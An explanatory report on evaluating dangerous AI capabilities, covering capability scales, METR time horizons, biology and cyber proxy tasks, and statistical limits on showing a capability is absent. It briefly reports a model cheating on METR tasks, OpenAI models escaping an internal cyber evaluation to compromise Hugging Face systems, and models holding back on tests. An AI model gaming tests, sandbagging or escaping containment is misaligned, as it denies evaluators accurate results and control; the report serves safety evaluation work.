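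The gap between the first two methods is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and a single puzzle set accounts for about 70% of it. The comparison with size is more convincing, because size alone did worse than both other methods on all 19 sets. A model's scores on related tests are therefore much more useful to an evaluator than its size.

### Extrapolating along task length

METR's time horizon takes a simpler approach to describing tasks, using the time a skilled person needs to complete them. METR runs models on tasks of known length and finds the length at which each model succeeds half the time. The formula is

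*P*(success) = *σ*(slope × (ln *h* − ln *t*))

where *t* is the human time and *h* is the model's horizon. This is the same curve as before, with ln *h* as the ability and ln *t* as the difficulty. But the difficulty now comes from a stopwatch, so an evaluator can assign one to a task that no model has attempted.

Time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. A well-specified programming exercise and an attempt to find out what a confused client wants may both take two hours, but models may be much better at the exercise. If the test suite consists mainly of neat, self-contained tasks, the horizon will overstate what a model can do in an ordinary job. The ADeLe paper compares task length to its own scale for the amount of work in a question and argues that any single dimension has limited power to predict or explain results.

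A more immediate problem arises when a model passes most of the longest tasks. The fitted curve then reaches 50% beyond the data, and small changes in the results can move that point a long way. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, and the longest tasks in the suite take eight hours. The table shows the horizon we get by drawing the curve through the model's success rates at one hour and eight hours.

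| Success on eight-hour tasks | Fitted 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 60% | 13 hours |
| 70% | 30 hours |
| 80% | 280 hours |

If there are ten eight-hour tasks, passing one more of them raises the estimated horizon from 30 hours to 280. The estimate can also fall when a model improves. If the model passes 70% of the eight-hour tasks and its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 90% to 95%, the curve becomes steeper and the horizon falls from 30 hours to about 18.

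METR ran into this problem in 2026. In May it listed the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June it reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated in some of its attempts. METR estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was scored. METR did not consider these figures robust. As of early September 2026, its public tracker had no later measurement.

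Counting a cheating attempt as a success lowers the standard for showing that a model can do a task. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which the attempt doesn't show. There is a good case for discarding the attempt, since the model wasn't trying to do the task as set, but that leaves fewer results where METR already has the least data.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to prepare because skilled people have to complete them first. It is also getting harder to find programmers willing to spend days on a task without AI assistance. For now, an estimate of "at least 16 hours" helps show that a model can do shorter tasks, but it gives no upper limit, so an evaluator can't use it to rule out the ability to do longer ones.

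### Predicting results on untested tasks

All these methods assume that an ability estimated from some tasks carries over to others. Ho and colleagues tested this assumption using METR's horizons. They fitted a straight line from estimated ability to the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models with a published horizon, then used it to predict the rest. The predictions accounted for 85% of the variation (*R*² = 0.85). Predictions from individual benchmarks had a median *R*² of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. Those from SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench were less accurate than predicting the same average horizon for every model.

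Combining benchmarks helped, but this was a fairly easy test. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and the benchmarks include plenty of mathematics and coding. The models also came from different years, so some correlation was to be expected, as with OpenAI's losses. Distinguishing between frontier models is harder. The ten most capable models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another, which corresponds to a factor of two in the horizon on the fitted line, so a modest error in estimated ability could put them in the wrong order.

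ADeLe had to predict results on more varied tests, and its AUROC of 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks means it put about one in four pairs of questions in the wrong order. Its AUROC was lower than on familiar questions by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the rest. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in their collection of questions, especially a shortage of very hard ones. The strongest models still got some questions right at the highest demand level, so the data did not clearly show the limits of their abilities. This is a problem for safety work, which usually concerns the strongest models.

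Kearns's errors also varied widely by task. The squared error was below 0.1 for questions about a table of penguins, but about 4.8 for working out who is lying and 5.9 for following a sequence of events. The event puzzles depend on an ability that appears mostly in the largest models, so weaker models' scores predicted stronger models' scores poorly.

The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis finds abilities by looking at how models differ, so it misses any ability that all the models have or all of them lack. It might miss a dangerous ability because no current model shows any sign of it. This limitation may also partly explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether language models have one, two or three latent abilities.

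An evaluator can therefore have some confidence in a prediction when the untested task resembles tested ones and existing models vary in how well they do on it. The 5% prediction for a test of difficulty 180 is reasonable if that test is a harder version of the others. If it requires a skill that the others don't, the true score could be far from 5%, and the evaluator couldn't tell from the fitted numbers.

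### Uneven profiles and construct validity

Even on ordinary benchmarks, models of similar overall ability have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. In the example with a slope of 0.1, a model of general ability 150 would score 27% on a test of difficulty 160. If its ability in the test's field were 20 points higher, it would score 73%. For example, a developer could create such a gap by training a model heavily on virology, and the model's overall index might barely change.

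Defenders of a single scale can reply that it fits the data well. The average *R*² was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These figures overstate the fit a little, because Ho and colleagues calculated them on the same scores they had used to fit the formula. Still, they suggest that general ability accounts for most of the differences between models. For a specific danger, Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the formula only to relevant benchmarks, which seems sensible if there are enough of them. An evaluator could also check how far models have exceeded their predicted scores in the past and add a margin of that size.

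Benchmarks may also fail to measure what their names suggest, which psychologists call the problem of construct validity. For example, a mathematics test with long, confusing questions may partly test reading. Zhou and colleagues used their ratings to check whether benchmarks covered too narrow a range of difficulty in the ability they are supposed to measure, or relied heavily on other abilities. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable ability in most of the other areas they rated. Several tests of reasoning about time contained questions of nearly the same difficulty, so they could not separate good models from very good ones.

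The ADeLe Team later compared the abilities that each of 14 benchmarks was claimed to measure with those it did measure, and calculated the overlap as a share of all the abilities on either list. SciBench scored highest, at 40%, and nine benchmarks scored zero. These results are probably too harsh. The LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, scored zero, though most people would agree that it involves logic. A test can fail this check because its questions don't cover a wide enough range of levels. The team is also promoting its own method as the alternative.

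The underlying point helps explain a long argument about whether language models can reason. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), a summary of the version of the ADeLe study that appeared in *Nature*, says both sides were partly right because they used tests that demanded very different levels of reasoning, and models could handle one level but not the other.

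One reply to the validity problem is to use many tests. Kearns argues that even if every mathematics benchmark has faults, combining them should give a better estimate of mathematical ability, because the faults will tend to cancel out. This works for unrelated faults, such as errors in individual answer keys, but not for shared ones, such as the systematic effects of phrasing that Jo and Wilson describe. All of Kearns's data came from multiple-choice puzzles, so averaging the scores can't show how the models do when they have to write an answer themselves.

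### Whether the scales have meaningful units

Critics' more basic objection to capability scales is that the spacing between models depends on the choice of curve. The formula treats the step from 50% to 73% on a test as equal to the step from 73% to 88% because it uses a sigmoid curve. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently, while leaving their order much the same. The scores can't show which spacing is right. IQ has the same problem, since nobody can show that the gain in intelligence from 85 to 100 equals the gain from 115 to 130.

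Time horizons avoid arbitrary units because they are measured in time, but equal increases in time may not be equal increases in ability. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. Measured in minutes, this one upgrade was a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined, but it was only about 1.3 doublings, which seems much more ordinary. Both measurements correctly describe the change in task length, but we can't tell from either how much more capable the new model was.

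Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of a capability score of 3 is unclear. They suggest interpreting scores by comparing models with familiar ones. For instance, the score of OpenAI's o1-mini is about half as far above GPT-4's as GPT-5's is. They also suggest converting scores into time horizons, though they call such interpretations fairly speculative.

For many safety decisions, though, knowing how the models rank is enough. Suppose a developer has tested an older model thoroughly and found that it falls just short of a threshold. If a new model scores clearly higher on relevant tests, the developer has reason to test it carefully or add safeguards, whether the gap is 5 points or 10. The lack of units becomes a serious problem when the developer wants to forecast how many months remain before a model crosses the threshold, because the forecast extends a trend line, and whether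 that line is straight depends partly on the chosen scale.

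## Substitute tasks for biological and cyber capabilities

General benchmarks can rank models, but evaluators studying a specific danger, such as a novice growing a lethal virus, need evidence closer to that danger. They can get it by replacing the dangerous task with safe ones that require the same skills. The estimate is only as good as the match between the substitutes and the original task. Results from 2026 suggest that the match is much closer for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

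### Breaking a threat into steps

An evaluator begins with a scenario that specifies the attacker, the target and the harm, then lists the steps the attacker would have to complete. Security specialists call this list a kill chain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, advises developers to look for bottlenecks in this chain, meaning the steps attackers find hardest (*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, 2026).

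Suppose a plan has four steps, and a novice has a 90% chance of completing each of the first three but only a 5% chance of completing the last. The chance of completing all four is 3.6%. If a model made one of the easy steps certain, this would rise to 4.1%. If it instead raised the chance of completing the hard step to 50%, the overall chance would rise to 36%. Evaluators therefore look for substitutes for the hard steps in particular, such as growing a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one, or using a simulated company network in place of a real one.

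The bottlenecks depend on the attacker. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place. A state laboratory has trained staff and equipment, so a model that explains basic laboratory methods adds little. A novice may learn a great deal from the same explanations and still fail for lack of materials. A test result is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which attacker it concerns.

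### The Frontier Model Forum's three designs

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common ways to turn such an analysis into a judgement about a model.

A relative capability assessment compares the model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged. If the new model scores consistently lower than one judged safe without safeguards, the developer can treat it as safe too. If the new model is about as capable as one that needed safeguards, the same safeguards should be enough. The comparison takes only days, but developers can't rely on it for a model that is clearly stronger than all its predecessors, as a leading developer's newest model usually is.

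A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can get an attacker past the hard steps. If one necessary step remains out of reach, the plan should fail. Developers often use expert performance as the standard and conclude that the bottleneck remains if a novice using the model does much worse. The Forum acknowledges that this assumes people well below expert level pose little risk. Experts may also choose the wrong step to test, and an attacker could combine two models that each fail the test alone.

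In a threat simulation assessment, people or models carry out a long stretch of the scenario with safe materials. The evaluators don't need to know in advance where the bottleneck is, because difficulty at any step affects the final result. For misuse by novices, the simulation is an uplift study. Because threat simulations are so expensive, the Forum suggests running them periodically to gauge the risk from current models in general, rather than for every release. A small study can miss a real effect, and a well-equipped laboratory removes obstacles that an attacker would face.

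### Precursor tasks

A developer also needs warning about models it hasn't built yet. It can get this by testing for precursors, which are abilities it expects a model to gain before the dangerous one. For example, a model will probably be able to write ordinary programs before it can hide malicious code in a complicated one. When a precursor appears, the developer is supposed to pause development or release until it has prepared safeguards.

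*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines the assumptions behind this plan. The dangerous ability has to depend on the precursor, or a model could acquire the ability without warning. The precursor also has to appear early enough for someone to notice it and act. Suppose a developer tests every six months and needs three months to build safeguards. A precursor that appears the day after a test will go unnoticed for six months, so the plan is safe only if the dangerous ability appears at least nine months after the precursor.

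There may be no gap between the two abilities. Both might result from a third, such as better planning, and appear together. A large increase in scale could also take a developer from a model with neither ability to one with both. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that nobody can currently justify the assumption rigorously, because no method can predict the size of the gap or whether one exists. They want regulators to make developers list and defend such assumptions, and to halt development when the defence is inadequate.

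That standard is demanding, and they accept that evaluations provide useful information even when developers can't meet it. They also think assumptions about substitute tasks are easier to defend for misuse by people than for AI systems acting alone. Experts have some idea of how a human attacker would proceed, but an AI system might find a route that doesn't require the ability being tested.

### From written biology tests to a laboratory trial

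By mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming most experts on a written test of virology troubleshooting. Written exercises with human participants were also concerning. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. (Odds ratios look larger than ratios of success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a 54% success rate, which is 2.7 times as high.) *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists an Anthropic study in which people drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon scored 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it.

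*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that, unlike these exercises, required participants to handle living cells. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience. They were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3 and Opus 4, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked.

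Together, the five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants received goals but no protocols or technical help, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either, although the group with models had higher success rates on four of the five. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (*P* = 0.059), and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also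 divided the four tasks after the introductory one into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a post-hoc analysis of all the tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with models as without, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

This is far less help than the written tests had suggested. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) had also expected more, predicting that 27% of participants would complete the core tasks with models and 12% without. But the trial can't show that the models made no difference, because so few people succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

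The trial does limit how large the effect could have been. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. An increase of that size would have produced about 25 completions in the group with models, which had four. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold increase from these models under these conditions. But at the top of the interval, the models would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%, which could matter a great deal if many people were trying.

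One explanation Hong and colleagues suggest for the gap between the written tests and the laboratory is that experts write the test questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or be able to recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect sequences and materials for the DNA task, and participants who used them requested the right materials no more often than the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words.

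The other explanation is that the participants didn't know how to use the models well. They had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image for analysis. If this explanation is right, more practised novices might do much better with the same models, whereas the first explanation implies that written tests overstate how much novices can do with a model. Participants who used the models more heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells. This is some evidence against the second explanation, though the heavy users may not have been skilled users.

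The trial also showed that experts can easily misjudge which step is the bottleneck. They expected growing cells to be a serious obstacle because people usually learn the skills from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it unaided. Assembling the DNA and producing the virus proved much harder than expected. An assessment based on those expectations might have focused on the wrong step.

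A real attempt might be easier or harder than these tasks. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. But they had limited hours and were not allowed to study at home or ask anyone for help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because models will improve and people will become more skilled at using them.

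An Anthropic exercise on reconstructing a virus, also in Vaccaro and colleagues' review, provides some evidence about a newer model. People scored 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The review gives no sample size, so the difference between the models may be noise. A ratio of 1.97 also doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 would nearly double success in a laboratory, because Opus 4 had a ratio almost as high, and novices with access to it in the trial completed the core tasks no more often than the other novices.

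### From isolated cyber exercises to simulated networks

Cyber evaluators can make their substitutes more realistic, because an attack on a simulated network uses much the same software as an attack on a real one. Their simplest exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in an isolated system to retrieve a hidden "flag". *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that no model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time a year later.

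The Frontier Model Forum notes that these challenges specify exactly what to look for, and that a model may have seen published solutions during training. They also test skills separately, whereas a real attack requires many steps in succession. If a model had a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps and couldn't retry any, it would complete all 32 only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would do so 72% of the time. Models can often retry, so these figures are too low, but they show why success on single exercises may not carry over to a whole attack.

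To test longer attacks, evaluators use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several connected machines. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It averaged 22 steps across ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It couldn't finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

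The table gives the number of complete solutions on each range.

| Range | Model | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
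| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The second set of Mythos results comes from AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also revised its estimate of the pace of cyber progress. With ten attempts each, the difference between three solutions and six could easily be luck. The first solution of Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, and it came from a later version of the same model. A developer that tested only when it released a new model could miss a change like this.

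Neither of these ranges had active defenders or defensive software, and the tests did not penalize a model for actions that would have set off alarms. On a real network, staff might notice the intruder and shut it out before the last step. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

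AISI then built a harder range. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a simulated research company with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts in the table and adds that an unrelated technical fault cut short one further run by GPT-6 Astra. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The range can still show whether other models have reached this level, but success rates on it can no longer distinguish the two best models.

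The newer model was also cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Cost is a useful supplement to success rate when every run succeeds, because it still differs between models and affects how many attackers could afford to use them.

Zero Energy still lacked important defences. Its machines had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to alerts, and AISI had turned off one standard security feature for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks. AISI had also disabled the models' own cyber safeguards, so the results reflect the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn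 of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or show that it could evade a capable security team.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", with good reason, because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved the results. But a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. The results therefore set a floor for an attacker who already has some access, but not for one starting outside the network. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

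The ranges also show roughly how little warning time a precursor can provide. Completing The Last Ones was an obvious precursor to completing a better-defended range. AISI reported the first in April and the second in December, so anyone who took the April result as a warning had less than eight months before a model could complete the better-defended range.

According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from an internal cyber evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident shows that models can succeed against at least one real organisation. But nobody designed it as a test, so it gives no success rate and can't show how well results on a cyber range predict results elsewhere.

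According to the Forum, most developers' cyber thresholds cover both attacks that a model carries out alone and help that it gives to people with little expertise. The ranges test only the first. For the second, Vaccaro and colleagues list one cyber study, in which Meta gave 62 of its staff a hacking challenge with and without a model. The study found no significant effect, but it used a model from 2024. The Forum recommends basing threshold decisions on several kinds of evaluation, though it admits that nobody yet knows which combination is sufficient.

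### Stating how similar two tasks are

Evaluators usually choose a substitute because experts think it resembles the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose expressing this resemblance as a number so that others can check it. Their proposal is similar to ADeLe's ratings of test questions, but applies to whole tasks that people carry out with tools and materials.

Their example describes each task by 18 ratings. These cover the thinking and expertise involved, the fields of knowledge, the resources needed, and risks such as how hard the activity is to detect. A task thus becomes a point in an 18-dimensional space, and an evaluator can compare two points with a measure such as weighted cosine similarity:

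similarity = Σ*wpt* ÷ √(Σ*wp*² × Σ*wt*²)

Here *p* and *t* are the ratings of the proxy and the target on a feature, *w* is the importance of that feature, and Σ means adding up over all 18. The result is 1 when the two sets of ratings have the same proportions. (Vaccaro and colleagues print a different denominator, under which doubling every weight would halve the score, presumably by mistake.)

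They compare a safe proxy, designing a way to make a harmless protein, with the target of planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials, and report a similarity of 0.78. They then convert this into the probability that the proxy is valid, meaning that uplift on the proxy has a correlation of at least 0.25 with uplift on the target:

*P*(valid) = *σ*(0.75 + 1.59 × similarity)

For a similarity of 0.78, this gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. But the two constants are illustrative assumptions, and they don't make much sense as estimates, because a proxy with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid. The standard for validity is also low. It is a correlation of 0.25, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation in uplift. Elsewhere in the paper, Vaccaro and colleagues ask for 25%, which requires a correlation of 0.5.

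To replace these constants with real estimates, researchers would have to measure uplift on many pairs of proxy and target tasks. They can't do this when the target is a real attack, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first showing that a proxy predicts results on similar safe tasks, then extending the method to less similar ones. Evaluators would still have to extrapolate to the dangerous task, but they could say how far. They would have little public data to start with, since only one of the nine results in Vaccaro and colleagues' review of public studies comes with its data.

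Cosine similarity also has a serious flaw when the main worry about substitutes is that they are too easy. It compares proportions and ignores overall level, so a proxy half as demanding as the target on every feature would receive a perfect score of 1. A measure based on the distance between the proxy's and the target's feature scores would avoid this.

The choice of features also affects the score. With equal weights, the formula above gives the two biological tasks a similarity of 0.90, which rises to 0.99 without the four risk features. A safe substitute has to differ from a dangerous task in its risks, so these features lower the score even when they have no effect on difficulty. None of the 18 features covers practical laboratory skill, so a written virology question and the laboratory work it describes could appear more alike than they are, which is the error that Hong and colleagues'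 trial exposed. Vaccaro and colleagues present the list as a first example for experts to revise, and such an omission is easier to spot in a published list than in an expert's unexplained judgement of similarity.

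## What a model's failure on a test shows

Suppose a model is tested on a good substitute for a dangerous task, such as breaking into a simulated server, and fails all 60 attempts. The model may lack the ability. It may also have the ability but have been unlucky, have lacked the right prompt and tools, or have held back on purpose.

How much a failure shows depends on how often a capable model would also fail. Suppose an evaluator starts out giving the model a 50% chance of having the ability, and a model without it would certainly fail the test. If a capable model would fail only 5% of the time, the failure lowers that chance to about 5%. If a capable model would fail 60% of the time, whether through bad luck, poor elicitation or holding back, the failure lowers it only to about 38%.

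### Bad luck

Luck is the easiest of these to deal with, because statistics can put a limit on it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator chooses a success rate that would be too dangerous, *p*₀, then runs *n* independent attempts and counts the successes. The evaluator starts by assuming that the true rate is *p*₀ or higher, and rejects that assumption only if it would make so few successes very unlikely, conventionally with a probability of 5% or less.

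When there are no successes, the calculation is short. A model with a success rate of *p* fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the evaluator can't exclude:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05¹ᐟⁿ

If a model fails all 60 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 4.9%. A model that succeeds 4% of the time would still fail all 60 attempts about 9% of the time, so 60 attempts are too few to rule out that success rate at 95% confidence.

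Showing that a model's success rate is below 1% takes 299 failures in a row. A single success raises the requirement to 473 attempts. Even a model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 tries. This many attempts is also expensive on long tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's Zero Energy range had a median cost of $168, so 299 of them would cost about $50,000.

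A success rate below 1% may not be low enough, because an attacker can try again. At 1%, the chance of at least one success in 500 tries is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Someone attacking a computer can often see at once whether an attempt worked, and the next attempt may cost very little. To keep the chance of any success in 500 tries under 5%, the rate would have to be about 0.01%, and an evaluator would need about 29,000 consecutive failures to show that. Each attempt at laboratory work may take weeks, so a rate that would be alarming for a cyberattack might matter less for growing a virus.

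Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a way to reduce the number of attempts, the sequential probability ratio test. The evaluator compares two success rates, such as an unacceptable 5% and an acceptable 1%, and updates the odds between them after every attempt. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, and each success divides them by 5. The evaluator stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 in either direction. If every attempt fails, that happens at the 72nd. A test with a fixed number of attempts and the same 5% risk of error in each direction needs 181. Counting runs that include a few successes, the sequential test takes roughly 110 attempts on average when the true rate is 1%, which is close to the saving of up to 40% that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report. The evaluator has to choose the stopping rule in advance, because someone who continues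 until the results look reassuring will clear too many models.

Testing for several capabilities requires more attempts at each one. Suppose a model had 20 dangerous abilities, each exactly at the limit, and the evaluator accepted a 5% risk of error on each. If the errors were independent, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one would be 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. With 20 capabilities, it raises the requirement for each from 299 straight failures to 597. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability were too small to support the accompanying policy claims.

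### Related tasks and narrow test sets

All these figures assume independent attempts. In practice, 60 attempts often means ten tries at each of six tasks, and a model that has failed a task nine times will probably fail it a tenth time. A standard correction for such grouping is

effective attempts = *n* ÷ (1 + (*a* − 1)*ρ*)

where *a* is the number of attempts per task and *ρ* is the correlation between results on the same task. With ten attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5, the 60 attempts are worth only about 11, and the upper bound rises from 4.9% to 24%. If every try at a task always gave the same result, they would be worth six, and the bound would be 39%.

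When every attempt failed, the evaluator can't estimate *ρ* from the results because they don't vary. The evaluator has to estimate it from other models that pass some of the tasks, or make a cautious guess. Spreading the same 60 attempts over more tasks gives a better measure of the model's general ability.

No correction can make up for a narrow test set. The bound applies to tasks like those in the test, and strictly only to the collection of tasks the evaluator sampled at random. Nobody samples cyber exercises at random from all the ways of attacking a hospital. If the exercises all involve web servers, 299 failures are weak evidence of how the model would do against a badly configured email system.

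### When finite testing can certify a capability

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (2026), Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study which claims about a whole family of tasks an evaluator can establish by testing a limited number of them. They find that this depends on whether the claim is about an average or every case.

Average performance is relatively easy to estimate. If an evaluator draws questions at random from a known collection, the average score on a large enough sample will be close to the average on the whole collection, however the model works internally. The evaluator needs more questions when the claim covers several settings, such as chemistry questions from students, factories and laboratories. In the worst case, results in one setting give no information about the others, so each setting needs its own sample, and 100 settings require 100 times as many questions as one.

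An evaluator needs fewer questions when the settings overlap, because the same answers can be reused with different weights. Wu and colleagues measure overlap by a quantity *V*, which is zero when *m* settings are identical and *m* − 1 when they have nothing in common. The number of questions needed grows with 1 + *V* instead of *m*. For 100 settings with a *V* of 1, an evaluator would need roughly a fiftieth of the questions required to test each setting separately.

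Claims about every case are much harder to certify. A single error would disprove the claim that a model always adds correctly, for example, and a finite test may miss a small group of errors. Wu and colleagues prove that this holds even if the evaluator knows that the model belongs to a class of limited size, such as circuits with a fixed number of components. Suppose a prompt can vary in 40 yes-or-no features, giving about 1.1 trillion versions, and the model shows a dangerous ability under only one. An evaluator who tried a million versions would have about a one in a million chance of finding it.

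A claim that a model lacks a capability has to hold under every set of conditions. The 4.9% bound from 60 failures applies only to the model's average success rate under the conditions tested.

Real models may be easier to certify than the proof suggests. The proof covers every possible model in the class, including one with a single strange exception in its behaviour, whereas an ordinarily trained model may behave similarly on similar prompts. Wu and colleagues accept that guarantees are possible when some known structure connects the model to the tasks. Nobody has yet shown what that structure is for large language models, so evaluators rely on judgement. The proof also assumes that the evaluator can only prompt the model, not inspect or retrain it. Developers can do both, and retraining is one of the most useful things they can do with a model that fails.

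### Poor elicitation

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it could achieve with the best available elicitation. Several methods can reduce it. Tools let a model run its own code and find out why an attack failed. A larger budget allows longer reasoning and more attempts. Fine-tuning can remove refusals and teach a model the format of a task it can already partly do.

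The gap between a model's test score and what it can do can be very large. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an old example. In one benchmark's first results, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. With better scaffolding from another team, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

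Repeating the test with the first setup would not have revealed this gap. If the first evaluators had made 100 independent attempts with five successes, their 95% upper bound on the success rate would have been about 10%. That bound would have been correct for their setup, but the success rate with the better setup was seven times as high. A measured score is therefore a lower bound on capability, provided that luck, memorised answers and cheating can't explain it.

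Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell when elicitation has reached its limit. A model might also learn a missing skill from material in its prompt, so a model that fails each part of a task might still complete the whole task.

They accept that there is a clear standard for evaluating misuse by people. Evaluators only have to be better than attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities, since an ability that no attacker can find does no harm. Developers have some advantages over attackers, including access to versions of the model without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it. These advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. Attackers also have more time, and can use methods invented after the evaluation ended.

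This standard doesn't apply to an AI system acting on its own, which might use an ability that no person had elicited. However, Barnett and Thiergart think the abilities of future systems may be easier to elicit, because developers will train them to use tools and carry out long tasks without special scaffolding. Developers have since moved in this direction, so a gap as large as the one between 5% and 71% may now be less common. AISI still treated its 2026 cyber results as a lower bound.

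An evaluator can roughly estimate how far a test understates a model's ability by retesting older models with new methods. If new methods raise last year's model from 20% to 35% on the same tasks, last year's evaluation was too low by at least 15 points, and this year's may also be too low. Developers decide in their policies how much margin to add for this.

### Models that hold back

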